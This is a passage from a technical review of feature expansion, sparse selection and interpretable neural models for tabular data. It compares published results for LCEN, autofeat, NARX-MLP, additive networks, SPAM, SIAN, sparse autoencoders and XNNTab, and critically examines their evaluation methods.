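The benchmark is still an imperfect test of SAFE-IML. Its extra features were a random sample of products, so the most useful products may have been missing. Each selector also kept a quarter or half of the candidates, whereas Wei kept six of 2,024 terms. The benchmark did not include orthogonal least squares.

The study also predates some strong networks for tabular data, and its 2023 rankings may not hold for them. One such network is TabM, which trains several MLPs at once while sharing most of their parameters. *Strategic inputs* (2025) tests a selection procedure on TabM and describes TabM as the state of the art on the TabRed benchmarks. More recently, *SelectArena* (2026) benchmarks selectors on real tabular data. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) is a meta-analysis of the data sets, baselines and experimental designs used to compare filter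 methods, which score features without training a predictive model.

### LCEN on measured data

Seber and Braatz compared LCEN with other methods, including linear models, random forests and neural networks. One task was to predict the freezing point of 395 diesel samples from the light they absorb at 401 wavelengths.

| Method | Test error (°C) | Wavelengths used |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4.39 | 401 |
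| MLP | 4.61 | 401 |
| Ridge regression | 4.83 | 401 |
| LassoNet | 4.83 | 401 |
| LCEN | 4.83 | 36 |
| LASSO | 4.90 | 39 |
| LCEN, higher cutoff | 4.91 | 29 |
| MLP with group LASSO | 4.92 | 80 |
| LCEN, higher cutoff | 5.52 | 13 |
| LCEN, higher cutoff | 7.40 | 6 |

The support vector machine, which predicts from the similarity between a new sample and the training samples, had the lowest error. LCEN had a 10 percent higher error but used less than a tenth of the wavelengths. It ran in about 7 seconds, compared with 121 for the MLP and 474 for LassoNet.

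This is good evidence for selection but offers little support for expansion. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on squared coefficients, had the same error as LCEN. The ordinary LASSO came within 0.07 °C of that error with only three more wavelengths. The test set had about 119 samples, so another random split could easily have reversed that difference.

Expansion mattered more for predicting the compressive strength of 1,030 concrete mixtures, which depends nonlinearly on eight inputs. LCEN had a test error of 5.73 megapascals, compared with 7.43 for an older linear model with interactions and 7.79 for a published algebraic formula. However, a random forest (5.10), an MLP with the group LASSO (5.47) and LassoNet (5.53) all had lower errors than LCEN. Gradient-boosted trees, which usually do well on data like these, had an error of 7.29, so some of the competing methods may have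 been poorly tuned.

Two simpler versions of LCEN also beat the full method on the concrete data. Leaving out the final fit gave an error of 5.53, and leaving out the clipping steps gave 5.50. Both parts were important for recovering the coefficients of the relativistic energy equation, but they were not needed for accurate prediction here.

Seber and Braatz point out that LCEN had the lowest validation error on concrete, at 4.66. But cross-validation had used that error to choose LCEN's settings, which tends to make it lower than the error on new data. Boston house prices showed the same problem, with LCEN's validation error 54 percent lower than an MLP's but its test error 6 percent higher (4.78 against 4.51, in thousands of dollars). Feature expansion still helped, since the linear models had test errors of about 6.4.

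The task was to estimate the number of rings in the shell of an abalone, a type of sea snail, which indicates the animal's age. LCEN had an error of 2.0 rings with all eight inputs, 2.1 with three and 2.2 with two. The best network also had an error of 2.0, and linear regression had an error of 2.1 with all eight inputs. LCEN therefore lost very little accuracy when it used only two or three inputs.

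LCEN's clearest advantage was in forecasting electricity load. Using readings from up to 168 hours earlier, it predicted the next 24 hours with an error of 14.9 megawatts, compared with 17.1 for the best of five neural networks. Its error rose to 24.7 for forecasts up to a week ahead. Seber and Braatz took the networks' results from another paper, so differences in data preparation may account for part of the gap. The result is still plausible, because a method similar to the LASSO won the forecasting competition that supplied the data. Seber and Braatz do not report how many terms the load model contains.

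The reported feature counts can also be misleading because they appear to refer to original inputs, not to terms in the equation. On the concrete dataset, every method used all eight inputs, and the versions of LCEN differed only in how many transformations of those inputs they kept. If the diesel count also refers to inputs, the diesel equation uses 36 wavelengths but may have more than 36 terms.

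### autofeat and other automated tools

On five data sets, Horn and colleagues compared autofeat with ridge regression on the original inputs and with a random forest. The scores are $R^2$ on test data, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | Diabetes | Boston | Concrete | Airfoil noise | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.383 | 0.748 | 0.564 | 0.508 | 0.310 |
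| Random forest | 0.354 | 0.870 | 0.892 | 0.934 | 0.558 |
| autofeat, one step | 0.400 | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.560 | 0.341 |
| autofeat, two steps | 0.353 | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.842 | 0.384 |
| autofeat, three steps | −12.4 | 0.048 | 0.824 | 0.883 | 0.342 |

Feature expansion was much more accurate than ridge regression on the concrete and airfoil noise data, where the relations are strongly nonlinear. A random forest was more accurate than expansion on every data set except diabetes. On concrete, the $R^2$ scores imply that autofeat's typical error was about 10 percent higher than the random forest's. In LCEN's own test, its error was higher by a similar 12 percent.

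The third expansion step made predictions much worse on the two smallest data sets. On diabetes, the squared error on the test data was more than 13 times that of always predicting the average, although the model had an $R^2$ of 0.638 on the training data. The library contained 32,161 features for only 442 patients, so many features could fit the training data by chance, and autofeat's threshold based on noise features did not prevent this. The type of feature may also have contributed. One of the features that autofeat selected most often after three steps was $1/(\sqrt{x_1}-\log x_2)$, which becomes very large when the two terms nearly cancel, so a single such case in the test data could greatly increase the average error.

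The selected models were not especially small either. Two steps added 42 features to the five original inputs for airfoil noise and 80 to the 12 for wine quality. Selection kept only a small fraction of the library, which had 9,959 new features for wine, but the final equation was still much longer than a linear model on the original inputs.

Schäfer, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?*, reviewed the usability of 53 methods from the literature. They found no code for 26 of them. Of the other 27, they managed to run 11 according to their tables, but 16 according to their text. autofeat was one of those that ran, and it had documentation but no active community of developers.

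None of the methods lets users limit both running time and memory, which is a serious drawback for feature expansion because the libraries are large. Schäfer and colleagues also criticise the evidence for some methods. Some tools use the test inputs, though not the test outputs, to construct features, and many papers compare them directly with tools that use only the training data. Part of the reported advantage may therefore come from the extra information.

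### Follow-up work from Sheffield

The closest real-data tests of SAFE-IML's approach come from Wei's own group. Sun, Wang and Wei (2025), in *NARX-MLP*, also expand the inputs into polynomial terms and train a network on a selected few, but their network classifies samples instead of predicting a number. NARX is the standard name in system identification for models that use past values of the inputs and outputs. The library contains terms up to the second degree. A LASSO-type penalty on the first-layer weights removes the weakest terms, and a forward search then adds the survivors one at a time, stopping when a new term no longer reduces

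$$\left(\frac{N}{N-\lambda k}\right)^2 \times \text{loss}_k ,$$

where $k$ is the number of terms, $N$ the number of samples and $\text{loss}_k$ the classification loss. The factor in front penalises longer models. With 492 training samples and $\lambda = 1$, an eleventh term has to reduce the loss by only about 0.4 percent to be worth adding, so the penalty is fairly weak.

On the first data set, the model used clinical measurements to classify 615 people into five groups, from healthy blood donors to patients with cirrhosis. On the second, it used brain recordings (EEG) to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The method kept 11 terms for the first data set and 20 for the second.

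| Method | Hepatitis accuracy | EEG accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NARX-MLP | 99.4% | 86.2% |
| Random forest | 98.0% | 78.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.7% | 77.0% |
| Convolutional network | 98.3% | 74.1% |
| LSTM network | 94.8% | 75.8% |
| Support vector machine | 96.9% | 64.9% |

On the hepatitis data, the lead over the convolutional network is 1.1 points. Sun and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patients, or 123 people, for testing, so this lead amounts to one or two patients.

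The lead on the EEG data is larger, but it is less convincing because Sun and colleagues assigned samples to the training and test sets at random, although the samples form a time series. The model uses each channel's current value and its last three, so neighbouring samples share three of their four time steps. The random split therefore puts near-copies of many test samples in the training set. All the methods could benefit from this to some extent, so the results don't show how well any of them would work on a later recording. Testing on a continuous block of time would have been fairer.

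The comparison also lacks an MLP trained on the original inputs and one trained on all the expanded terms. Without these, the study can't show whether the advantage comes from expansion, selection or the choice of network. Wei's simulations had a similar gap. The selected terms for hepatitis include the liver enzyme AST by itself and the product of creatinine and another enzyme, GGT. Sun and colleagues cite such terms as evidence of interpretability, but did not ask clinicians whether the product term made sense.

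*A novel ensemble machine learning approach for interpretable modeling* (Sun and Wei, 2026) addresses the disagreement between selection methods. Its method, NARX-FCN-PageRank, runs several of them on the expanded library and connects two features in a network if the same methods select both. It then scores the features with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives a high score to features connected to other high-scoring features. As in stability selection, near-duplicates such as $x^2$ and $x^3$ may score low, and a false term that every method selects would still score highly. According to the abstract, the method keeps fewer features "without compromising predictive performance", but the abstract gives no figures.

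*A Unified Machine Learning Framework for Modelling and Feature Selection* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis supervised by Wei, reports further results. The full text is under embargo until July 2027, so these results are public only in the abstract. The abstract reports accuracies of 97.79 percent on obesity data and 90.34 percent on EEG eye-state data. Combining several selectors gave 97.44 percent on Parkinson's data with eight nonlinear features and 99.17 percent on heart recordings with twelve.

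The abstract does not explain how Sun divided the data or how large the test sets were. An accuracy of 97.44 percent matches 38 correct answers out of 39, and 39 is a fifth of the 195 voice recordings in a widely used Parkinson's data set. If Sun used that data set, the model may have been tested on only 39 recordings and misclassified one. That data set contains several recordings of each person, so it would also matter whether the same person's recordings appeared in both the training and the test data. The thesis extends the approach to regression, the task for which Wei proposed SAFE-IML, but the abstract gives no regression results.

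### Accuracy per feature kept

All these studies measure accuracy relative to the number of features kept, but they count features differently. Cherepanova and colleagues fixed the number in advance. Seber and Braatz apparently counted original inputs, Horn and colleagues counted the terms that expansion added, and the Sheffield group counted selected terms. The choice can change how sparse a model appears. autofeat's two-step model of airfoil noise needs only five measurements, so it would have at most five features by Seber and Braatz's count, but its equation has more than 40 terms. A fair comparison would report both numbers, although neither shows how well a person understands the model. It would also report how often the same features reappear when the data change, because two selectors can reach the same accuracy with different lists.

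## Networks that learn their features instead of choosing from a list

A selection method can find the right transformation only if the library contains it. Alternatively, the analyst can fix the structure of the model, for instance as a sum of a few functions of one input each, and let training determine the shape of each function. The structure then keeps the model simple, as the library did before.

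### Additive networks

Statisticians have used such sums since the 1980s under the name generalized additive models. In a neural additive model, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, each function is a small neural network. The prediction is

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

A reader can plot every $f_i$, read an input's contribution off its curve and add up the contributions. This design does not select features, so a model with 100 inputs has 100 curves.

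*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) points out that a curve plotted from sampled points can miss a sharp dip between them, and that the dip may be deep enough to reverse the model's decision. The paper uses formal verification to prove which inputs are enough to determine a prediction.

An additive model cannot represent a product. Suppose that $y = x_1x_2$, with independent inputs. If both are uniform on $(0,1)$, the best additive approximation is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.25$, which explains 86 percent of the variance. If both are uniform on $(-1,1)$, the best additive approximation is zero everywhere and explains none of the variance. *SelectPFN* (2026) states more generally that sparse additive models cannot detect a variable that matters only through an interaction.

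### SparXnet

Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, add selection to this design. Their network, SparXnet, has $K$ pathways. Each one takes a weighted average of the $d$ inputs and passes it through its own network $f_k$, and the output is a linear combination of the results:

$$F(x) = \beta + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k f_k\Bigl(\sum_{u=1}^{d} W_u^k x_u\Bigr), \qquad W_u^k = \frac{e^{w_u^k/\tau}}{\sum_{v} e^{w_v^k/\tau}} .$$

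The second formula, called softmax, turns the trainable numbers $w_u^k$ into positive weights that add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread across the inputs. If a pathway has three inputs with $w$ equal to 1, 2 and 0, their weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the second input gets 0.99995 and the others almost nothing. Training starts at a high temperature so that no single input dominates a pathway too early. The temperature then gradually falls to 1 percent of its starting value, by which point each pathway should depend on a single input.

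The analyst sets the number of pathways directly, which is simpler than tuning a LASSO penalty until the right number of terms remains. But two pathways can end up using the same input, and a pathway may remain a blend of several inputs. A curve for the response to a mixture of age and income is much harder to interpret than a curve for either one.

The guarantee in the paper's title is about predictions on new data. Ledent and Liu worked out how many samples are enough for the SparXnet model with the lowest training loss to have an expected loss close to that of the best possible SparXnet model. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number is proportional to $K$ and to the square of $L$, the steepest slope that any $f_k$ may have. It grows only logarithmically with the number of original inputs. It doesn't depend on the number of weights in each $f_k$, because a function of one input with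 a limited slope can't vary much, however large the network that computes it.

This result describes how the required sample size grows, but it does not give a usable number. With six pathways, seven inputs and every other constant in the theorem set to 1, the bound on the excess loss falls below 1 only at about 40 billion samples. For a loss capped at 1, the bound is uninformative with fewer samples, because the excess loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. The theorem also covers pathways that blend inputs, so it does not guarantee that the network selects the right inputs, which the consistency results for the LASSO address.

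Ledent and Liu tested selection on 1,000 samples of $y = x^2 + 2\sin x + 3$ plus noise, with between two and five irrelevant inputs. A single pathway selected the true input in every run. Its test error was between 0.004 and 0.005, compared with about 0.12 for the LASSO and between 0.03 and 0.42 for an ordinary network. Both comparisons are weak. The LASSO had only the original inputs, and adding their squares and cubes would have removed its disadvantage, since a cubic matches this curve to within about 0.001 on average. In the ordinary network's two worst results, the training error was as high as the test error, so the network had failed to train rather than simply overfit to the irrelevant inputs.

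A second test had five relevant inputs and five irrelevant ones. SparXnet usually recovered at least as many relevant inputs as the LASSO, but with eight pathways it recovered slightly fewer, probably because some pathways selected the same input.

On real data, the score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

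| Data set | Logistic regression | Neural additive model | Ordinary network | XGBoost | SparXnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.854 | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.924 | 0.899 |
| Breast cancer | 0.998 | 0.645 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Credit risk | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.893 | 0.949 | 0.910 |
| Customer churn | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.838 | 0.832 |
| Heart disease | 0.945 | 0.546 | 0.874 | 0.950 | 0.853 |
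| Recidivism | 0.716 | 0.669 | 0.668 | 0.715 | 0.703 |

Ledent and Liu say that SparXnet ranks among the top three models on every data set, but it ranks fourth on heart disease. Logistic regression, which is easier to interpret than any set of curves, beats SparXnet on four of the six data sets. The neural additive model's scores on breast cancer and heart disease are so low that it was probably not trained properly. SparXnet's scores may be slightly too high, because Ledent and Liu tuned the random split into training and test data along with other settings.

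The example model predicts loan defaults with six pathways. It uses five of the seven inputs, and two pathways share the interest rate. One of its curves shows risk rising sharply at interest rates above 20 percent, which a loan officer could easily check against experience. But this model has an AUC of 0.82, lower than the 0.851 of logistic regression and well below the 0.910 in the table.

### Every product without a list

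Pairwise additive models can represent products because they add a function $f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$ for each pair of inputs. A reader can plot each function as a surface, but thirty inputs have 435 pairs, and *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) notes that fully inspecting such a model requires looking at all of them.

SPAM (Scalable Polynomial Additive Models), from Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, includes every product but never writes the products out. A quadratic model has a weight $w_{ij}$ for each product $x_ix_j$, and these weights form a symmetric matrix. Any symmetric matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each built from one vector $u_l$ and one number $\lambda_l$, so

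$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}x_ix_j = \sum_{l=1}^{r}\lambda_l\,(u_l\cdot x)^2 .$$

For example, $x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, which has two pieces. SPAM learns the vectors and numbers directly and keeps $r$, the rank, small. Higher degrees work the same way, and the full model of degree $k$ is

$$P(x) = b + u_1\cdot x + \sum_{l=2}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{r_l}\lambda_{li}\,(u_{li}\cdot x)^l .$$

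A SPAM with $d$ inputs and total rank $r$ has $O(rd)$ parameters, whereas a full library has $O(d^k)$. One of the data sets, a collection of newsgroup posts, has 146,016 word features, which form about 10.7 billion pairs. A quadratic SPAM of rank 100 would represent these pairs with fewer than 15 million weights. The coefficient of the product of any two inputs $i$ and $j$ is still easy to recover, as $2\sum_l \lambda_l u_{li}u_{lj}$.

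A small rank reduces the number of parameters, but using one assumes that it is enough for the data. Sharing vectors between classes can also reduce the number. For a task with 200 bird species and 278 attributes, Dubey and colleagues used a rank of 800, although a 278-by-278 matrix never needs a rank above 278. Their model still has only about 440,000 parameters because all the species share the same vectors. A separate full quadratic for each species would need 7.8 million.

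SPAM also takes square roots in its quadratic part to keep products on the same scale as the inputs, so the term for a pair becomes $\sqrt{x_ix_j}$. For positive inputs, the term for a square, $\sqrt{x_i^2}$, is then just $x_i$, so the linear version has no separate term for curvature in one input. The neural version replaces the square roots with learned functions.

The results below are prediction error for California house prices, AUC for FICO (a credit data set), and accuracy for the other data sets. "Degree 2" means products of two inputs. Dashes mark models that Dubey and colleagues did not report.

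| Model | House prices (error) | FICO | Forest cover | Newsgroups | Birds (CUB) | Birds (iNaturalist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all pairs listed | 0.729 | 0.791 | 0.760 | – | 0.762 | 0.429 |
| Neural additive model | 0.572 | 0.799 | 0.736 | – | 0.763 | 0.419 |
| SPAM linear, degree 2 | 0.647 | 0.794 | 0.773 | 0.847 | 0.779 | 0.461 |
| SPAM neural, degree 2 | 0.491 | 0.801 | 0.777 | – | 0.776 | 0.469 |
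| SPAM neural, degree 3 | 0.487 | 0.802 | 0.886 | – | 0.775 | 0.472 |
| Ordinary network | 0.501 | 0.794 | 0.969 | 0.849 | 0.768 | 0.458 |
| XGBoost | 0.443 | 0.793 | 0.886 | – | 0.719 | – |

The top row, a penalised linear model with every pair as a separate feature, is the closest to a fixed library. Linear SPAM does better on all five data sets where both ran. The low rank may have reduced overfitting, but the rescaling could also explain part of the difference. Learned shapes helped most on house prices. They made little difference on the bird data, whose inputs record whether a bird has some attribute, so a curve adds little.

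Forest cover is the exception to the claim that pairs of inputs are enough to match an ordinary network. Adding products of three inputs raised accuracy from 0.777 to 0.886, and learning eight functions per input instead of one raised it to 0.941, still short of the ordinary network's 0.969. Dubey and colleagues also tested nine other data sets. SPAM beat two other additive networks on eight of them, but XGBoost had the best result on six.

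Dubey and colleagues normally select terms only when they explain a prediction. They calculate how much each term contributes and show the largest few. Participants in their user study saw seven. This list is short, but it can change from one prediction to the next, and the omitted terms still affect the output. A penalty during training can also remove terms permanently. On the CUB data, keeping 6 percent of the pairs was enough for competitive accuracy, but that still left about 2,300 pairs.

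### Choosing which interactions to learn

A model with thousands of pairs is unreadable, so other researchers choose the interactions before training the final network. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (SDAMI; Hung, Lin and Calhoun, 2025) does this for data with few samples and many inputs. SDAMI first fits a sparse additive model and keeps the inputs that model uses. A group LASSO then separates the inputs that act alone from those that interact, and each selected effect gets its own small network. These networks learn the final curves, but the group LASSO still selects effects using a fixed library of basis functions.

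The screening step depends on what Hung and colleagues call an effect footprint, the change in average output that an input usually causes even when it acts only through an interaction. In the earlier example with inputs on $(0,1)$, the average of $x_1x_2$ for a given $x_1$ is $x_1/2$, which changes with $x_1$. On $(-1,1)$ the average is always zero, so $x_1$ has no footprint. Hung and colleagues prove when this happens and consider it rare in practice, because real inputs are seldom independent and perfectly symmetric.

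The tests of SDAMI used six kinds of equation, with 150 inputs and between 150 and 450 samples. With four separate effects and 150 samples, SDAMI had a mean squared error of 0.68, compared with 4.77 for the LASSO and 14.37 for an ordinary network. The output's variance is about 14, so the network did no better than always predicting the mean. SDAMI found every relevant input in the two cases without interactions and almost never selected an irrelevant one.

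Interactions were harder to detect. In the three cases that mix separate effects with an interaction, the true positive rate was about 0.75. Doubling the sample to 300 did not improve it, although in theory the method should find all the effects given enough data. The test interaction was also a favourable one because it is a product of two positive functions, so each variable still has an effect when the other is averaged out. LassoNet did much worse, but its rate in one of these cases fell from 0.14 to 0.02 when the sample doubled, which suggests that its settings were poor.

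The benefit of including interactions varied between real datasets. On data from 200 diabetes patients, with 40 noise inputs added, SDAMI explained 51 percent of the variance with interactions and 33 percent without them, while LassoNet explained 44 percent. On brain responses to 300 images, each described by 1,800 features, SDAMI explained 30 percent with interactions and 27 percent without them, and the LASSO also explained 27 percent.

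*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) describes a three-step procedure for building these networks, called SIANs. The procedure looks for interactions in a network that has already learned the task.

1. Train an ordinary network on all the inputs.
2. Measure how strongly sets of inputs interact in that network. Start with single inputs, and consider a larger set only if enough of its subsets were strong.
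3. Train a new additive network with one small subnetwork for each set that passed.

For a smooth function, the strength of a pair is the average of $(\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j)^2$. For $x_1x_2$ it equals 1 on both $(0,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so this measure doesn't depend on a footprint. However, the first network must have learned the interaction, and the results of Passemiers and colleagues show that this is far from certain when there are many irrelevant inputs.

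SIAN's results show what each level of interaction adds. The figures are errors, except for Higgs, where they are AUC.

| Data set | Single inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to five inputs | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bike sharing | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
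| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Song year | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Higgs (AUC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

Interactions between pairs of features gave most of the improvement on bike sharing and wine. On appliance energy, every interaction made predictions worse. An ordinary network outperformed all the restricted ones only on the two largest data sets, songs and Higgs.

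Enouen and Liu report that SIAN has an average rank of 3.00 among eight models over seven data sets, ahead of 3.71 for the next best model. That figure matches their tables only if SIAN uses whichever interaction limit performs best on each test set. With the limit fixed at pairs, its average rank would be about 3.6.

The bike-sharing model is easy to read. A surface for hour and working day and a curve for temperature together account for 84 percent of the variance. On working days, demand peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and on other days it stays steady through the afternoon. In a hospital model, the predicted risk of death falls as patients become more alert but rises again near the top of the scale, probably because less alert patients receive extra care. This curve describes the model accurately but should not be read as the effect of alertness on survival.

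*SCAN* (2026) adds up learned functions of single inputs and passes each sum through an S-shaped function, which makes the inputs in that sum interact. Sparse weights determine which inputs each sum contains, so the analyst doesn't need to list candidate interactions or set a maximum order. In a test with one true product, *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) finds that choosing the right pair matters more than adding more pairs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) reports higher accuracy than earlier pairwise additive models, but does not compare against a method that selects terms from a polynomial library. *Neural Additive Experts* keeps one plot per input and draws a band around the curve to show how much the other inputs can shift it. The band shows that interactions exist but does not describe each one.

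### Learned shapes and fixed libraries

Most of these studies use the LASSO or another linear model as a baseline, usually fitted to the original inputs alone. There is still no direct comparison with selection from an expanded library, so the case for either approach depends partly on examples with a known equation.

With a library, the analyst must list the possible transformations in advance. A network that learns the shapes needs no such list, but someone still has to choose the number of pathways, the size of the networks and the highest order of interaction. Learning the shapes also takes more data. Hung and colleagues tested SDAMI on 100 simulated chip lifetimes, where its error without interactions was 0.736, compared with 0.276 for the LASSO. SDAMI without interactions could in principle have matched the LASSO, since every linear model is also an additive model, but 100 samples were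 too few to learn the curves well.

Choosing features from a list can produce an equation with a few terms, which lets a reader calculate predictions by hand and compare the coefficients with theory. For the planets, LCEN's equation contains the exponent 3/2. A learned curve would fit the same points closely, but the reader would have to guess the formula. Curves are better at showing thresholds and peaks. A polynomial would need many terms to reproduce the two rush-hour peaks in the bike-sharing data, and readers would not recognise the peaks from the coefficients.

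A fixed library includes interactions as products up to some maximum degree, and sparse selection then removes those that aren't needed. Among networks that learn their features, SparXnet excludes interactions unless a pathway blends inputs, SPAM limits their rank, and SIAN allows a set of inputs to interact only after testing its subsets. These choices can matter a lot, as in Wei's second simulation, where six polynomial terms explained over 99 percent of the output. An additive network could learn $x_{13}\sin(x_{13})$ exactly, but its best approximations of the two interactions, $x_2|x_5|$ and $4x_{20}/(1+e^{x_{21}})$, would be $0.5x_2$ and $2x_{20}$. It would explain at most 93 percent of the output and miss $x_5$ and $x_{21}$ entirely. A pairwise network could represent the whole equation, but it would have to find the right two pairs among 210.

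Learned shapes work better when the library contains neither the needed function nor a good substitute. In the earlier example of $y = x_1^2$, a library without squares can make the LASSO select the wrong input, whereas an additive network can learn the parabola from $x_1$ itself. However, training does not determine a learned curve's shape outside the range of the data, so extrapolating from it is no safer than extrapolating from a polynomial with the wrong terms.

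## Expanding and selecting features inside a trained network

SIAN searches a trained network for interactions and then trains a new, simpler network to use them. Other methods keep the trained network and apply expansion and selection to its activations, the numbers that the units in a layer produce for a given input. The network has already transformed and combined the original inputs, so the analyst does not need a library of powers and products. But the resulting features have no formulas, and someone has to work out what they mean.

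### Sparse autoencoders

A network's units are usually poor features to select from because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer represents more features than it has units, with each feature corresponding to a direction in activation space. These directions can overlap with little interference as long as few features are active at once.

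A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small network that takes the activations $h$ of one layer, a list of $d$ numbers, and expands them into a longer list $z$ of $m$ feature activations. It then reconstructs $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder, on the left, uses ReLU to replace negative numbers with zero. In the decoder, on the right, each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average over many inputs of

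$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}|z_j| .$$

The penalty has the same form as the LASSO's, but it applies to the features' activations instead of to fixed coefficients. The autoencoder can therefore use different features for each input, whereas a polynomial model uses the same terms for every input. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives 16, 32 and 64 as typical values of $m/d$. At 32, an autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, has 73,728 features. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies TopK to a network trained on brain recordings.

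An example with three features in two dimensions shows why sparsity matters. Suppose the three feature directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and the encoder takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction, with no bias terms. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder reconstructs $h$ exactly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the reconstruction is half as long as $h$.

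Unlike a term in a polynomial library, such as $x_1x_2$, which is defined before anyone selects it, an autoencoder's feature is only a direction, so researchers infer its meaning from the inputs that activate it most. For language models, they usually ask another language model what those inputs have in common, but the answer can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that picked out Italian examples with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

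The autoencoder selects a few features for each input. Selecting features for a particular task takes a further step, either fitting a sparse linear model on the features or scoring how strongly each one affects the output.

### XNNTab: features with rules as names

The closest counterpart to SAFE-IML for tabular data is XNNTab, which is designed for classification (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025, *XNNTAB*).

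1. Train an ordinary network to classify the samples.
2. Train an autoencoder on the activations $h$ of the last hidden layer. The decoder reuses the encoder's weights, so $\hat h = M^{\top}z$ with $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mh+b)$.
3. Retrain the network's final linear layer $W$ to classify from $\hat h$ instead of $h$.
4. Merge the two linear steps. Since $W\hat h = (WM^{\top})z$, the score for each class is a weighted sum of the feature activations.

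To name a feature, the method collects the training samples that activate it strongly. A rule learner then looks for simple conditions that only samples in this group satisfy. On the Adult data, where the task is to predict high income, one feature has the rule "age at most 20.5 and at most 24.5 working hours per week".

The rules describe the features incompletely. Only 754 of the 1,758 people who strongly activate this feature meet its rule, and this share ranges from 24 to 82 percent across the Adult features that Elhadri and colleagues list. The weights also multiply continuous activations, whereas a rule is either true or false. Elhadri and colleagues describe the prediction as a linear combination of rules, but they did not measure how well the rules alone would predict.

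Near-duplicates appear here too. Three of the Adult features have rules for unmarried people with limited education and differ mainly in their age limits (37.5, 34.5 and 31.5). Elhadri and colleagues list removing redundant rules as future work.

The scores below are macro F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number and gives every class equal weight.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Ordinary network | XGBoost | XNNTab |
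|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Customer churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.955 |

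XNNTab matches the ordinary network on every data set and beats logistic regression and decision trees on all but credit risk. XGBoost beats XNNTab on six of the seven data sets. Logistic regression was a fairly weak baseline because it had no derived features. A linear model with selected products, or an additive model, would have been a more informative comparison.

The match with the ordinary network is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, because any autoencoder that reconstructs $h$ closely will preserve the network's accuracy.

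The size of the explanations is more revealing.

| Data set | Columns in the data | Learned features | Active per prediction | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 15 | 64 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Customer churn | 11 | 64 | 33 | 1.8 |
| Credit risk | 21 | 57 | 19 | 2.9 |
| Spam | 58 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 175 | 115 | 2.2 |
| Gestures | 32 | 64 | 32 | 2.8 |
| Car ratings | 7 | 88 | 27 | 2.2 |

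Each rule is short, with 2.4 conditions on average, but a prediction involves many rules. For credit risk, a reader has to go through 19 rules with about 55 conditions in total. On four of the data sets, a typical prediction uses more features than the data have columns, although some of the column counts appear to include the output. The forest cover model's autoencoder has 175 features for 175 units, so there is no expansion, and two thirds of the features are active at a time.

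Only the spam model is clearly compact, largely because its network's last hidden layer has just five units. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that having many active features limits interpretability. XNNTab has no step that selects features for the task, and every active feature contributes to the prediction.

### Sparse final layers

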